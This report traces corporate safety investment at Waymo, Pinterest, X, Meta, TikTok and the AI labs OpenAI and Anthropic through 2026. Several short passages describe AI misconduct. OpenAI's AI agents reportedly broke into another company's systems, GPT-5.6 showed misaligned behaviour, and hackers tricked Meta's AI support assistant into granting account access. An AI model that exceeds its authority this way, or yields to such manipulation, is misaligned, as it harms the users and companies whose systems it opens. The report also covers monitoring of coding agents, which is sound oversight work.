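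Most larger companies acted later than Pinterest. During measles outbreaks in early 2019, the congressman Adam Schiff wrote to Facebook and Google about vaccine misinformation. YouTube removed advertising from anti-vaccination channels that February, and Facebook announced in March that it would make anti-vaccination posts less prominent.

Pinterest's restriction had a short ramp time because it required a decision and some changes to its search engine, rather than the thousands of reviewers that Facebook had been hiring. The restriction also hid accurate information. In August 2019 Pinterest began showing results again, but only from health organisations such as the World Health Organization. Nobody has established whether the policy led more people to vaccinate their children, so it is better evidence that a company can act early than that acting early reduced harm.

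### Why they acted early

| Possible reason | Waymo | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier incidents | Inattentive employees in 2013; a slow collision with a bus in 2016 | Known anti-vaccine posts; Russian political posts that users had copied to the site by 2017 |
| A rival's failure | Uber's fatal crash in 2018 | Facebook's scandal over false news from late 2016 |
| Expected regulation | California's testing rules, in force from 2014 | Little sign of any before 2019 |
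| The founders' views | Google's founders backed a long project with safety as a stated aim | The founders wanted a site for ideas and plans rather than argument |

Waymo's most important choice was to stop relying on a human supervisor. It made that choice about five years before Uber's crash, because of a near miss in its own tests. Waymo noticed the near miss because it had put cameras in the cars and watched the recordings. Uber also had cameras but rarely used them.

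Uber's crash may still have encouraged Waymo to publish more about its safety. Regulation certainly helped, because companies have had to report driverless crashes to NHTSA since 2021, and Waymo builds its comparisons from those reports. The law does not require Waymo to publish the comparisons, which also serve as advertising now that the results are good.

Facebook's failure plausibly influenced Pinterest, which wrote its medical policy while Facebook was under attack over false news and had found some of the same Russian material on its own site. But few other platforms drew the same lesson about vaccines, which suggests that Pinterest's leaders and staff made a difference. Pinterest also had little to lose by blocking vaccine searches, since people mainly used the site to plan meals, homes and weddings. Facebook would have given up more, because its users argued about vaccines every day.

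### Three companies out of dozens

The NTSB counted 62 developers with permits to test self-driving cars in California in 2019, the best known being Uber, Cruise and Waymo. Only 16 companies nationwide had given the federal government the voluntary safety report it requested.

Waymo, Cruise and Uber also started at different technical levels. In 2016 Waymo's test drivers in California had to take over 0.2 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 18.5 times for Cruise, according to Fortune (2017), which reported that Uber's rates also compared poorly. The companies tested on different roads, so the comparison is rough, but Waymo's software appears to have been far ahead before any of the three had a major crisis. Better driving makes a self-driving car safer, so it is hard to separate the effect of Waymo's safety programme from that of its better engineering.

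The two companies also differed in funding. Waymo raised $2.25 billion from outside investors in 2020, while Uber's unit expected to run out of funds by the end of 2021. A company with a wealthy owner can afford to delay a launch until its safety case is complete. The company that spent first may simply have been stronger in other ways, as with the hospitals that bought security early.

Survivorship bias makes the comparison too favorable to early spenders. In a hypothetical group of 20 careful companies and 20 careless ones, 15 of each run out of money before they carry a passenger, and one of the five remaining careless companies has a famous accident. A writer who remembers only the five careful survivors and the one disaster will conclude that care nearly always leads to success, though most of the careful companies failed and four of the careless ones did well. Argo AI, which Ford and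 Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022 because its owners stopped funding it, not because of a crash. Companies like Argo seldom appear in accounts of safety, whatever they spent on it.

Evidence from within a single company avoids some of these problems. Volvo's simulations suggested that the emergency braking Uber had switched off might have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber could have kept that protection without spending as much as Waymo, by stopping its own radar and Volvo's from interfering with each other. Its engineers did this within nine months of Herzberg's death.

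## Safety staff cuts at social media companies, 2022–2026

Facebook's safety workforce kept growing for about four years after its 2017 pledge. In November 2022, Twitter and Meta began large layoffs, and by 2026 TikTok and Meta were shifting much of their content review to software. These cuts give a rough idea of how long safety investment prompted by an incident lasts, though the companies' published figures don't show some of the largest cuts.

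### Twitter after the takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees the following week. Yoel Roth, who then led trust and safety, said the first round had removed only about 15% of that department and had affected frontline moderators least. Roth resigned days later, and further cuts followed. Musk renamed the company X in 2023.

The best record of the safety staff who remained after the cuts comes from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can legally require online platforms to answer its questions. In January 2024, it published the worldwide staff numbers that X had given it.

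| Type of staff | 28 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X's total number of moderators fell by only 13%, because nearly all of them worked for contractors. The loss of four out of five engineers was the most serious, because the remaining moderators relied on tools that engineers build. The overall figure of 30% therefore probably understates how much the cuts weakened X.

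In January 2024 X announced that it would employ 100 full-time moderators at a "Trust and Safety center of excellence" in Austin, Texas. They would focus on child sexual exploitation but also enforce other rules, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas* (2024). The announcement came days before X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, testified to the Senate about children's safety online. At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin drew attention to the timing of such announcements, Fortune (2024) reported.

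The planned 100-person office in Austin would have almost tripled the number of moderators X employed directly, but it would have replaced only about 8% of the trust and safety jobs lost by May 2023. A former member of the safety staff told Fortune (2024) that the original plan was for 500 people. *Musk's X aims to hire 100 content moderators in Austin* (Dang) reports that X hoped to fill all 100 posts by the end of the year. In early February it was unclear whether X had hired more than about a dozen people. X may have timed the announcement to the hearing, even if it had planned the office earlier.

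### Moderator counts under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, requires them to publish how many people moderate content for European users but does not set a minimum. They must give a figure for each official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications and training, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains.

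TikTok's reports give the clearest series. Kroet (2024) reported the first two TikTok figures below, and the last comes from Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The late 2025 figure is based on TikTok's statement that it had since added 64 moderators. X's first count comes from Daily Dot. Its second is an estimate based on the European Commission's finding that X had cut its team by almost 20%, which EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation* describes.

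| Reporting period | TikTok's EU moderators | X's EU moderators |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autumn 2023 | 6,287 | 2,294 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | about 1,850 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | – |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | – |

TikTok had 41% fewer moderators in early 2026 than two years before. Its European audience was still growing, by 9 million people in the latest six months. In Berlin, TikTok planned to replace a trust and safety team of about 150 with software and outside contractors, and the staff went on strike in July 2025. A fall in TikTok's headcount can therefore mean that work has moved to software, another company or both.

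Moderator counts can be misleading. In 2023, X reported 2,294 moderators for the EU, but it had 2,356 worldwide in May of that year. It had apparently counted nearly everyone who could review posts in English, wherever the posts came from. Fewer than 10% of the 2,294 worked mainly in a language other than English, including 81 in German, 20 in Spanish and two in Italian.

Moderator numbers for individual languages are more useful than totals per user. X in 2023 and TikTok in 2026 each had about 20 moderators per million European users, but X's moderators were also reviewing posts from the United States and elsewhere. The Media Leader reported that researchers found X had one moderator for Bulgarian, which averaged 92,000 posts a day, and one or two for Italian, which had 78 times as many posts, or more than 7 million a day. The researchers found that YouTube gave most of the languages it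 covered proportionately more moderators than English.

User numbers are unreliable too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight platforms filed on a common EU template, covering the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even with every Dutch business and a month's foreign tourists included, the possible total is only about 28.5 million. All eight platforms had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data.

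The moderator counts leave out engineers, investigators and policy staff. They also began almost a year after Musk's first layoffs, so they exclude X's largest cuts. The counts do not measure what the moderators achieved. INACH, a network of organisations that combat online hate, found that X's report did not meaningfully connect the number of complaints about illegal hate speech with the number of posts removed. Meta included hate speech in a broader category of illegal content.

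### Meta's cuts in stages

Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, about 13% of its employees, and 10,000 more the following March. It did not say how many of those laid off worked on safety. Most of its content reviewers worked for outside firms, so layoffs of Meta's own employees would not have affected them directly. Meta kept reporting that 40,000 people worked on safety and security, the figure it had first published in 2021. It may have spared those teams or not updated the figure.

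Meta announced a clearer reduction on 7 January 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Its automated filters would look only for illegal content and the most serious violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user complained. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but said that Meta would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. While making these cuts, the company promised to add staff to handle appeals.

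Later that year Meta began to automate the reviews that new products had to pass before launch. Under the new system, product teams fill in a questionnaire and AI assesses the risks, replacing up to 90% of human reviews, according to internal documents described by The Decoder, an AI news site. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle complex cases. Fortune (2025) reported that Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought some automation would help but too much would make the reviews worse.

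This change could matter more than the loss of a similar number of content reviewers, because product reviews could prevent harm before launch. An AI system that assesses a product from its developers' answers may also miss dangers the developers didn't think of.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI for more content review over the next few years and rely less on outside firms (Meta, 2026). By June, large language models were handling half of the review requests that had previously gone to people, and Meta aimed to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year. The target applied to tasks, and only for certain types of content, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, although some headlines described it as replacing 90% of reviewers.

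Contractors lost work first because Meta could let their firms' contracts expire. The 8,000 employees Meta laid off in May 2026 included members of its integrity teams, which work against abuse and manipulation, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

### How long the added capacity lasted

The time a company took to cut its safety staff depends on the starting point. Counting from its public commitment shows how long it kept its promise, and counting from its highest published staff number shows how quickly growth turned into decline.

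| Company | Public commitment | Highest published count | First large cut | Years from commitment | Years from highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Meta, staff | October 2017 | September 2021 | November 2022 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Meta, automated detection | October 2017 | – | January 2025 | 7.2 | – |
| Twitter | March 2018 | October 2022 | November 2022 | 4.7 | under 0.1 |
| TikTok | – | First half of 2024 | By the end of 2025 | – | up to 1.5 |

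Twitter's starting date is when its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, promised to make conversation on the site healthier, but he was not setting a hiring target. Meta's first row is also uncertain because the 2022 layoffs covered the whole company. TikTok has no starting date because its European staffing did not follow any single scandal of its own.

Five years is a reasonable estimate of the time between a company's commitment after a scandal and its first large cut, but it is based on only two companies. Both made their cuts in the same month, during the same advertising slump, so they are not independent measurements. If advertising had slumped in 2020 and stayed weak, the estimate might have been three years.

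Microsoft still used its secure coding process 20 years after Gates's memo, probably because it had become part of how the company's engineers worked. Facebook hired reviewers quickly through outside contracts, which also made the reviewers easy to remove. But permanent employment did not protect staff at X, which kept most of its contractors and dismissed most of its safety engineers when its owner wanted a smaller company.

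### Why the companies cut

Falling revenue best explains the timing of the first cuts. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, its first annual decline as a public company, and Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Both companies also cut many jobs unrelated to safety. Falling revenue doesn't explain Meta's later cuts, because its revenue was growing strongly again by January 2025. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that automated review would save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its investments in AI, according to heise. Meta denied that cost was the reason.

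Political change is a very plausible explanation for Meta's announcement of January 2025. Zuckerberg made it 13 days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and cited the recent elections as a turning point for free expression. Ben Leiner, a lecturer at the University of Virginia's business school, told Fortune (2025) that the new policy was a way to win favour with the incoming administration while saving money. At Twitter, the change of owner mattered more than the change of government, since Musk had bought the company partly to loosen its rules. Neither political change nor new ownership explains why TikTok cut its moderators in Europe, where regulation was becoming stricter.

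Automation is the most likely reason for TikTok's reductions and for Meta's in 2026. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026. To make all of those removals, each of its 3,738 moderators would have had to take down more than 200 uploads per working day, in addition to checking posts that broke no rules. Automation cannot explain Twitter's cuts, because a company planning to replace moderators with software would need its safety engineers.

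Fading public attention is harder to test as an explanation for the cuts. It doesn't explain the timing of any one cut, but it probably made all of them less damaging to the companies, since a company gets little credit for prevention while it is working. X's Austin plan suggests that attention still had some effect in 2024, when the prospect of a Senate hearing led X to promise 100 jobs, a much smaller promise than Facebook had made to the Senate in 2017.

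### Can software do the same work?

Cutting moderators does not necessarily reduce safety if software does the work as well as they did. Meta reported that its language models made 13% fewer errors and caught 10% more violations than human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In other tests, Meta found that its new systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had noticed, and detected twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams had, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

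The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta previously covered about 80 languages. That could be a large improvement for people whose languages had few or no moderators. Software can also detect patterns across an account, such as Meta's example of a login from a new place followed by a new password and profile changes. Each of these might look harmless to a person on its own.

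Meta ran these tests itself, and some of its employees disagree with its conclusions. One said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta was introducing them too quickly for proper oversight. Cutting errors by 13% would lower Barrett's figure of 300,000 a day only to about 261,000. The models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, so Meta will need to keep enough people to judge new kinds of abuse and check the models' decisions.

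*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) supports combining software with human review. The study found that software alone could not identify hate speech reliably without wrongly flagging many other posts, but that it was good at choosing which posts people should check first. Simulations suggested that this approach could greatly reduce users' exposure to hate speech and cost a platform less than the fines it might otherwise face.

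Replacing staff with AI also gives attackers a new target. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts in 2026 by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access. Meta had promoted the assistant in March as a quick way to reset a password. The assistant does not review posts, so the break-ins provide little evidence of how accurately Meta's other models moderate content.

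### Did harm increase?

The eSafety Commissioner reported that after the takeover, X took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of abuse in private messages. These delays are closely connected to staffing, though X also changed its rules and priorities in the same months.

Abusive language also became more common. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that use of derogatory terms for gay men rose by 58%, and for transgender people by 62%, according to APC. X sued the group over its research, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2024. A 2025 study by Hickey and colleagues found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after Musk's purchase than in the months before. But the rise began shortly before the sale, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy. X had also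 restored many banned accounts, which could have increased abuse even with a full safety team.

Twitter's larger workforce had not removed most hate speech either. The 2026 study of enforcement found that 80% of hateful tweets posted on a single day in September 2022, the month before the takeover, were still online five months later. Part of that period fell after the layoffs, but moderators had more than a month to act before Musk took over.

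Meta defends itself by arguing that its earlier enforcement also did harm. In January 2025 it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. EFF, an American civil liberties group, agreed that automated moderation had caused many errors, including the removal of posts by gay and transgender people. But EFF objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, and that the changes would allow more abuse of gay and transgender people.

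Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half in the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose slightly. Meta attributed the increase in violent content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more of it. The increase was small relative to all views on Facebook, but violent content's share of views grew by roughly 30% to 50%.

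## What AI labs built before a major incident, 2015 to mid-2026

Social media companies hired most of their safety staff after a scandal and made their first large cuts about five years later. Several AI labs, by contrast, employed safety researchers years before they had anything to sell, because their founders expected future AI systems to be dangerous. No accident at these labs prompted that early spending, so nearly all of it counts as anticipatory.

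### Safety teams before products

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that could do most of the economically valuable work people do. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, writes that the company has employed many researchers on AGI safety since its founding. They look for ways to keep such a system from causing a catastrophe. OpenAI did not sell access to a general-purpose model until 2020. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, also had safety researchers years before Google offered the public a chatbot.

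Much of the early work was alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In 2017 researchers at the two labs jointly developed a way to train a system from human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model is trained on many of these choices to predict what people prefer, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that model scores highly. With about 900 choices, the researchers taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code.

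OpenAI later used the same technique to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Goldman reports that several of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons came from people working on AGI safety. The early spending was therefore useful before the danger it was meant for arrived. It also made the models easier to sell, so the labs would probably have paid for some of this research even if they had cared only about their products.

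Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Dubach, they argued that a lab competing on safety would push its rivals to improve. The company raised $124 million that May and did not release its chatbot, Claude, until almost two years later. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* that the founders thought OpenAI was too relaxed about safety, especially the risk that AI posed to humanity's survival. Anthropic's founding therefore resembles a response to another company's failure, although OpenAI had not yet had a serious public one.

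The period without products was short. By early 2026 Anthropic counted more than 30 new products and features in January alone.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People had already misused Claude for fraud, and cybersecurity researchers reported that someone had used it to steal data from the Mexican government. In 2024 several prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought that fears about AI threatening human survival were exaggerated.

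This is the usual objection to spending early, and it is weaker for catastrophes than for chatbot errors, which a lab can correct as they occur. But Khlaaf's criticism shows that a company can start one kind of safety work early and another late.

### Rules written in advance

In 2023 the labs began to publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required when a model reaches certain capabilities. Anthropic released its first in September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

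To write a framework, a lab first names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then chooses tests for that ability and sets out the protections a model would need if the tests found it, such as stronger security against theft and filters that block questions about weapons. Finally, the lab promises not to release the model until those protections are ready. In some early frameworks, labs also promised to pause development if they could not make a model safe enough.

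A lab that keeps to its safety framework spends on protections when a test result calls for them, without waiting for someone outside the lab to be harmed. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The framework also gives a lab a commercial reason to start early, since waiting for the test result before building filters would delay the launch.

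### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. The company set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and secured 400 more over the next four years, Superalignment would receive 20 of the 500 units, or 4%. That would still have been a large amount for a research team.

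OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the resources it had promised, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

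By contrast, Facebook passed the hiring target in its 2017 pledge months early. It had made the pledge to a Senate subcommittee during a scandal, and its executives had to keep reporting progress to legislators and investors. OpenAI made its promise without such pressure and published no running total of the computing power it had delivered. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only after the team had collapsed. A promise made before an incident may be easier to break for this reason. But Facebook also had the simpler task, because it could hire reviewers through outside firms without taking anything from its product teams, while OpenAI could not use the chips it gave to Superalignment to train or run its other models.

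Safety researchers kept leaving OpenAI in the summer of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told Goldman in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He thought the others had individually given up as the company turned towards products. Kokotajlo was already concerned about the company's culture before November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon rehired him. He said it "sort of sealed the deal" when three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

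Kokotajlo had left in April 2024, so he probably relied on former colleagues for the later number. Still, Goldman names ten other people who had left, including Leike and the co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman, which makes a loss of about 14 believable. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

His figures cover only long-term safety, and OpenAI employed other people to make its current models safe. Some members of Superalignment moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. In May 2024 OpenAI created a committee to make recommendations on safety and security, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. The company lost many of its long-term safety specialists, but its total safety staff may have grown in the same months.

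### From separate teams to a merger

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several more times over the next two years.

| Date | Change | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands Superalignment after ten months | Both leaders leave; some researchers join other teams |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, leaves | OpenAI reassigns the staff |
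| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment after about 16 months | Its seven members move elsewhere in the company |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under its head of alignment | The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, leaves |

Gizmodo describes Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment. OpenAI formed the team in September 2024 and called its closure a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned five months later, after nine years at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the work of Brundage's group went to OpenAI's new chief economist, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go.

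The merger of July 2026 was broader. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Zeff that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That week OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

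There is a good case for merging the teams, because a safety researcher who joins a project at the start can change how a model learns, but one who joins a week before launch can do little more than recommend a delay. Microsoft's engineers reached a similar conclusion about software after 2002 and made product teams responsible for the security of their own code.

But Microsoft also kept a central team outside the product groups to carry out a Final Security Review. OpenAI's merger puts one executive in charge of both developing models and limiting their risks. The merger need not conflict with the European code, because OpenAI could still assign risk monitoring to someone other than Glaese, as the code suggests. But the merger makes it more important for someone outside the research division to have the power to stop a launch.

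In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Gizmodo offered the charitable explanation that a young industry is still working out where safety work belongs, and noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Whatever the reason, frequent changes slow research, especially on long projects, because researchers spend time learning new priorities and rebuilding working relationships. Superalignment, for example, had a four-year goal but lasted less than a year.

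Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The merger happened the same month OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, so it was too recent to have done much to cause or prevent the break-in.

### How many people work on safety?

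The best-known estimate comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce, and called this a "rough estimate". *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, objects that Olson left "safety" undefined, so the total could combine alignment researchers with people who enforce rules against abuse.

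Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the size of the AI safety field since 2022, produced much lower numbers in September 2025.

| Estimate | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | People working on AGI safety | About 16 at OpenAI |
| McAleese, September 2025 | Technical safety researchers | 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI |
| Olson, March 2026 | People working full-time on safety | About 373 at four labs |

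McAleese's figures for the three labs add up to 85, less than a quarter of Olson's total. Growth since McAleese's count explains very little of the gap. McAleese found that the number of technical safety researchers worldwide was growing by about 21% a year, which would raise 85 to about 94 by March 2026. Including xAI would also add few people, since Mentat cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three.

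Mentat gives a reported figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI, while McAleese counted 15. Most of the difference must come from whom each included. The larger group probably includes people who build filters, investigate misuse and test products before launch. McAleese was looking for technical researchers and listed another ten people at OpenAI under governance. McAleese's numbers are also lower because they came partly from organisations' websites, which seldom list everyone who works on a subject. Kokotajlo was also trying to count specialists and reached a very similar figure of 16.

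Olson's total is more useful for estimating what share of their workforce the labs devote to preventing harm of any kind, and McAleese's for estimating how many people work on controlling future systems. On the narrow definition, the share falls below 1%.

OpenAI's growth could quickly change the share of its staff who work on safety. In March 2026 the company planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to MetaSignal Daily's *Daily AI News* (2026). If about 200 of its staff worked on safety at the time, they made up just under 5% of the company. OpenAI would need almost 400 safety staff by December to keep the same share. If it added none, the share would fall to 2.5%.

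The labs could settle the question by publishing their own numbers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its safety centre had ten or more staff.

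OpenAI and Anthropic replied that they had several teams working on safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including tests for dangerous abilities and efforts to read a model's reasoning. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability and safeguards groups, and a red-team group that tries to make models misbehave before outsiders do. Counting the people in one department would therefore miss those in the others, just as counting security specialists would have missed most of the engineers in Microsoft's 2002 halt.

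Headcounts also leave out computing power. OpenAI told the institute that it used one of its strongest models to monitor its standard internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The monitor reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning, and alerts staff to anything that may conflict with the user's intentions or company rules. A few engineers could run such a system, but no team could run it without enough chips.

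These are good reasons to distrust a low estimate, but they do not explain why a lab cannot give any number. The institute had asked companies to count each person once, according to their main team, which resolves most of the overlap. Without figures from the labs, outsiders cannot tell whether a reorganisation has spread safety work more widely or reduced it.

### What the labs were hiring for

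Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the labs' open positions in early March 2026.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
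| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category of job openings at both companies. Many of these jobs are technical, such as helping a customer fit an AI system into its business. OpenAI had 21 openings in chip development, about 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings. About 200 of them would have been in sales and 50 in research.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job advertisements show the jobs a company hopes to fill, not the staff it has. One advertisement may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. The research category is also an imprecise measure of safety hiring, because it includes people who make models more capable, while some safety jobs may fall under engineering or policy. Research's share can also shrink while the number of researchers rises, if the company is growing fast enough.

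The data are therefore poor evidence that the labs were neglecting safety, though they are better evidence that the labs were becoming more commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic started as research organisations, but by 2026 they were recruiting more than twice as many people to sell AI as to study it. A safety team in such a company has to compete for chips and time with many more colleagues who have customers to serve.

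### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public after tests showed it was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and web browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance, with some runs costing less than $50.

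A more cautious outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but reported less confidence that it was much better at finding them.

A test of the model's abilities, run before criminals could use it, determined the timing here. Waymo similarly decided to stop relying on human supervisors after an internal test in 2013. Both companies found the danger early because they had already paid people to look for it.

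The restriction was still only partly an anticipatory investment, because attackers had already used earlier versions of Claude, and the theft of Mexican government data was a related public failure. Anthropic was acting early against a much more powerful form of a harm that had already begun. It probably gave up some sales by waiting, though the announcement also showed potential customers how capable the model was.

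About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Microsoft took much longer, 15 months, to release its first major product after Gates's memo, but Anthropic started with a safeguards team already in place. The quick release did not show that the safeguards were good enough. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security, and the company could not restore access until July.

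### Promises that depend on competitors

The delay of Mythos Preview applied to one model, and at the same time the labs were weakening their general promises to stop when a model became too dangerous. The AI Safety Index, which the institute published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally.

| Company | First framework | Change to its commitments | Its own account of putting the framework into practice |
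|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Will consider a pause, depending on competitors | Mostly done |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Can adjust its requirements in response to competitors | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Effectively dropped its pause commitment | Fully done |
| Meta | February 2025 | Weakened its pause commitment | Mostly done |

OpenAI was still putting its framework into practice at least 28 months after the first version, though it had revised the document since. Google DeepMind reported that its framework was fully in operation, but this is limited evidence of progress because a company can finish sooner by removing its hardest commitment.

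A lab has a reasonable argument for pausing only if others do. If the most careful company stops alone, customers and researchers may move to less careful ones, and the world may be no safer. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a joint slowdown or pause by several companies. The institute objected that nobody had defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

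The labs' promises now make exceptions for competition, which is also the pressure most likely to make a company take risks. A unilateral pledge would have been useful chiefly under that pressure. One of the Index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If the founders were right that a careful lab could raise its rivals' safety standards, a lab that weakens its own commitments could also lower them.

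Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. xAI failed, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so a panel with other views might have given higher grades. The weakened pledges are firmer evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

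The reviewers also examined who had authority to act on a warning. At OpenAI, senior leaders could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the risks of new models. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a launch without top executives' agreement. OpenAI also disclosed that outside experts had finished testing its latest model only after many of its own teams had begun using it. The tests could still have delayed the public release, but they came too late to protect OpenAI from anything the model did inside the company.

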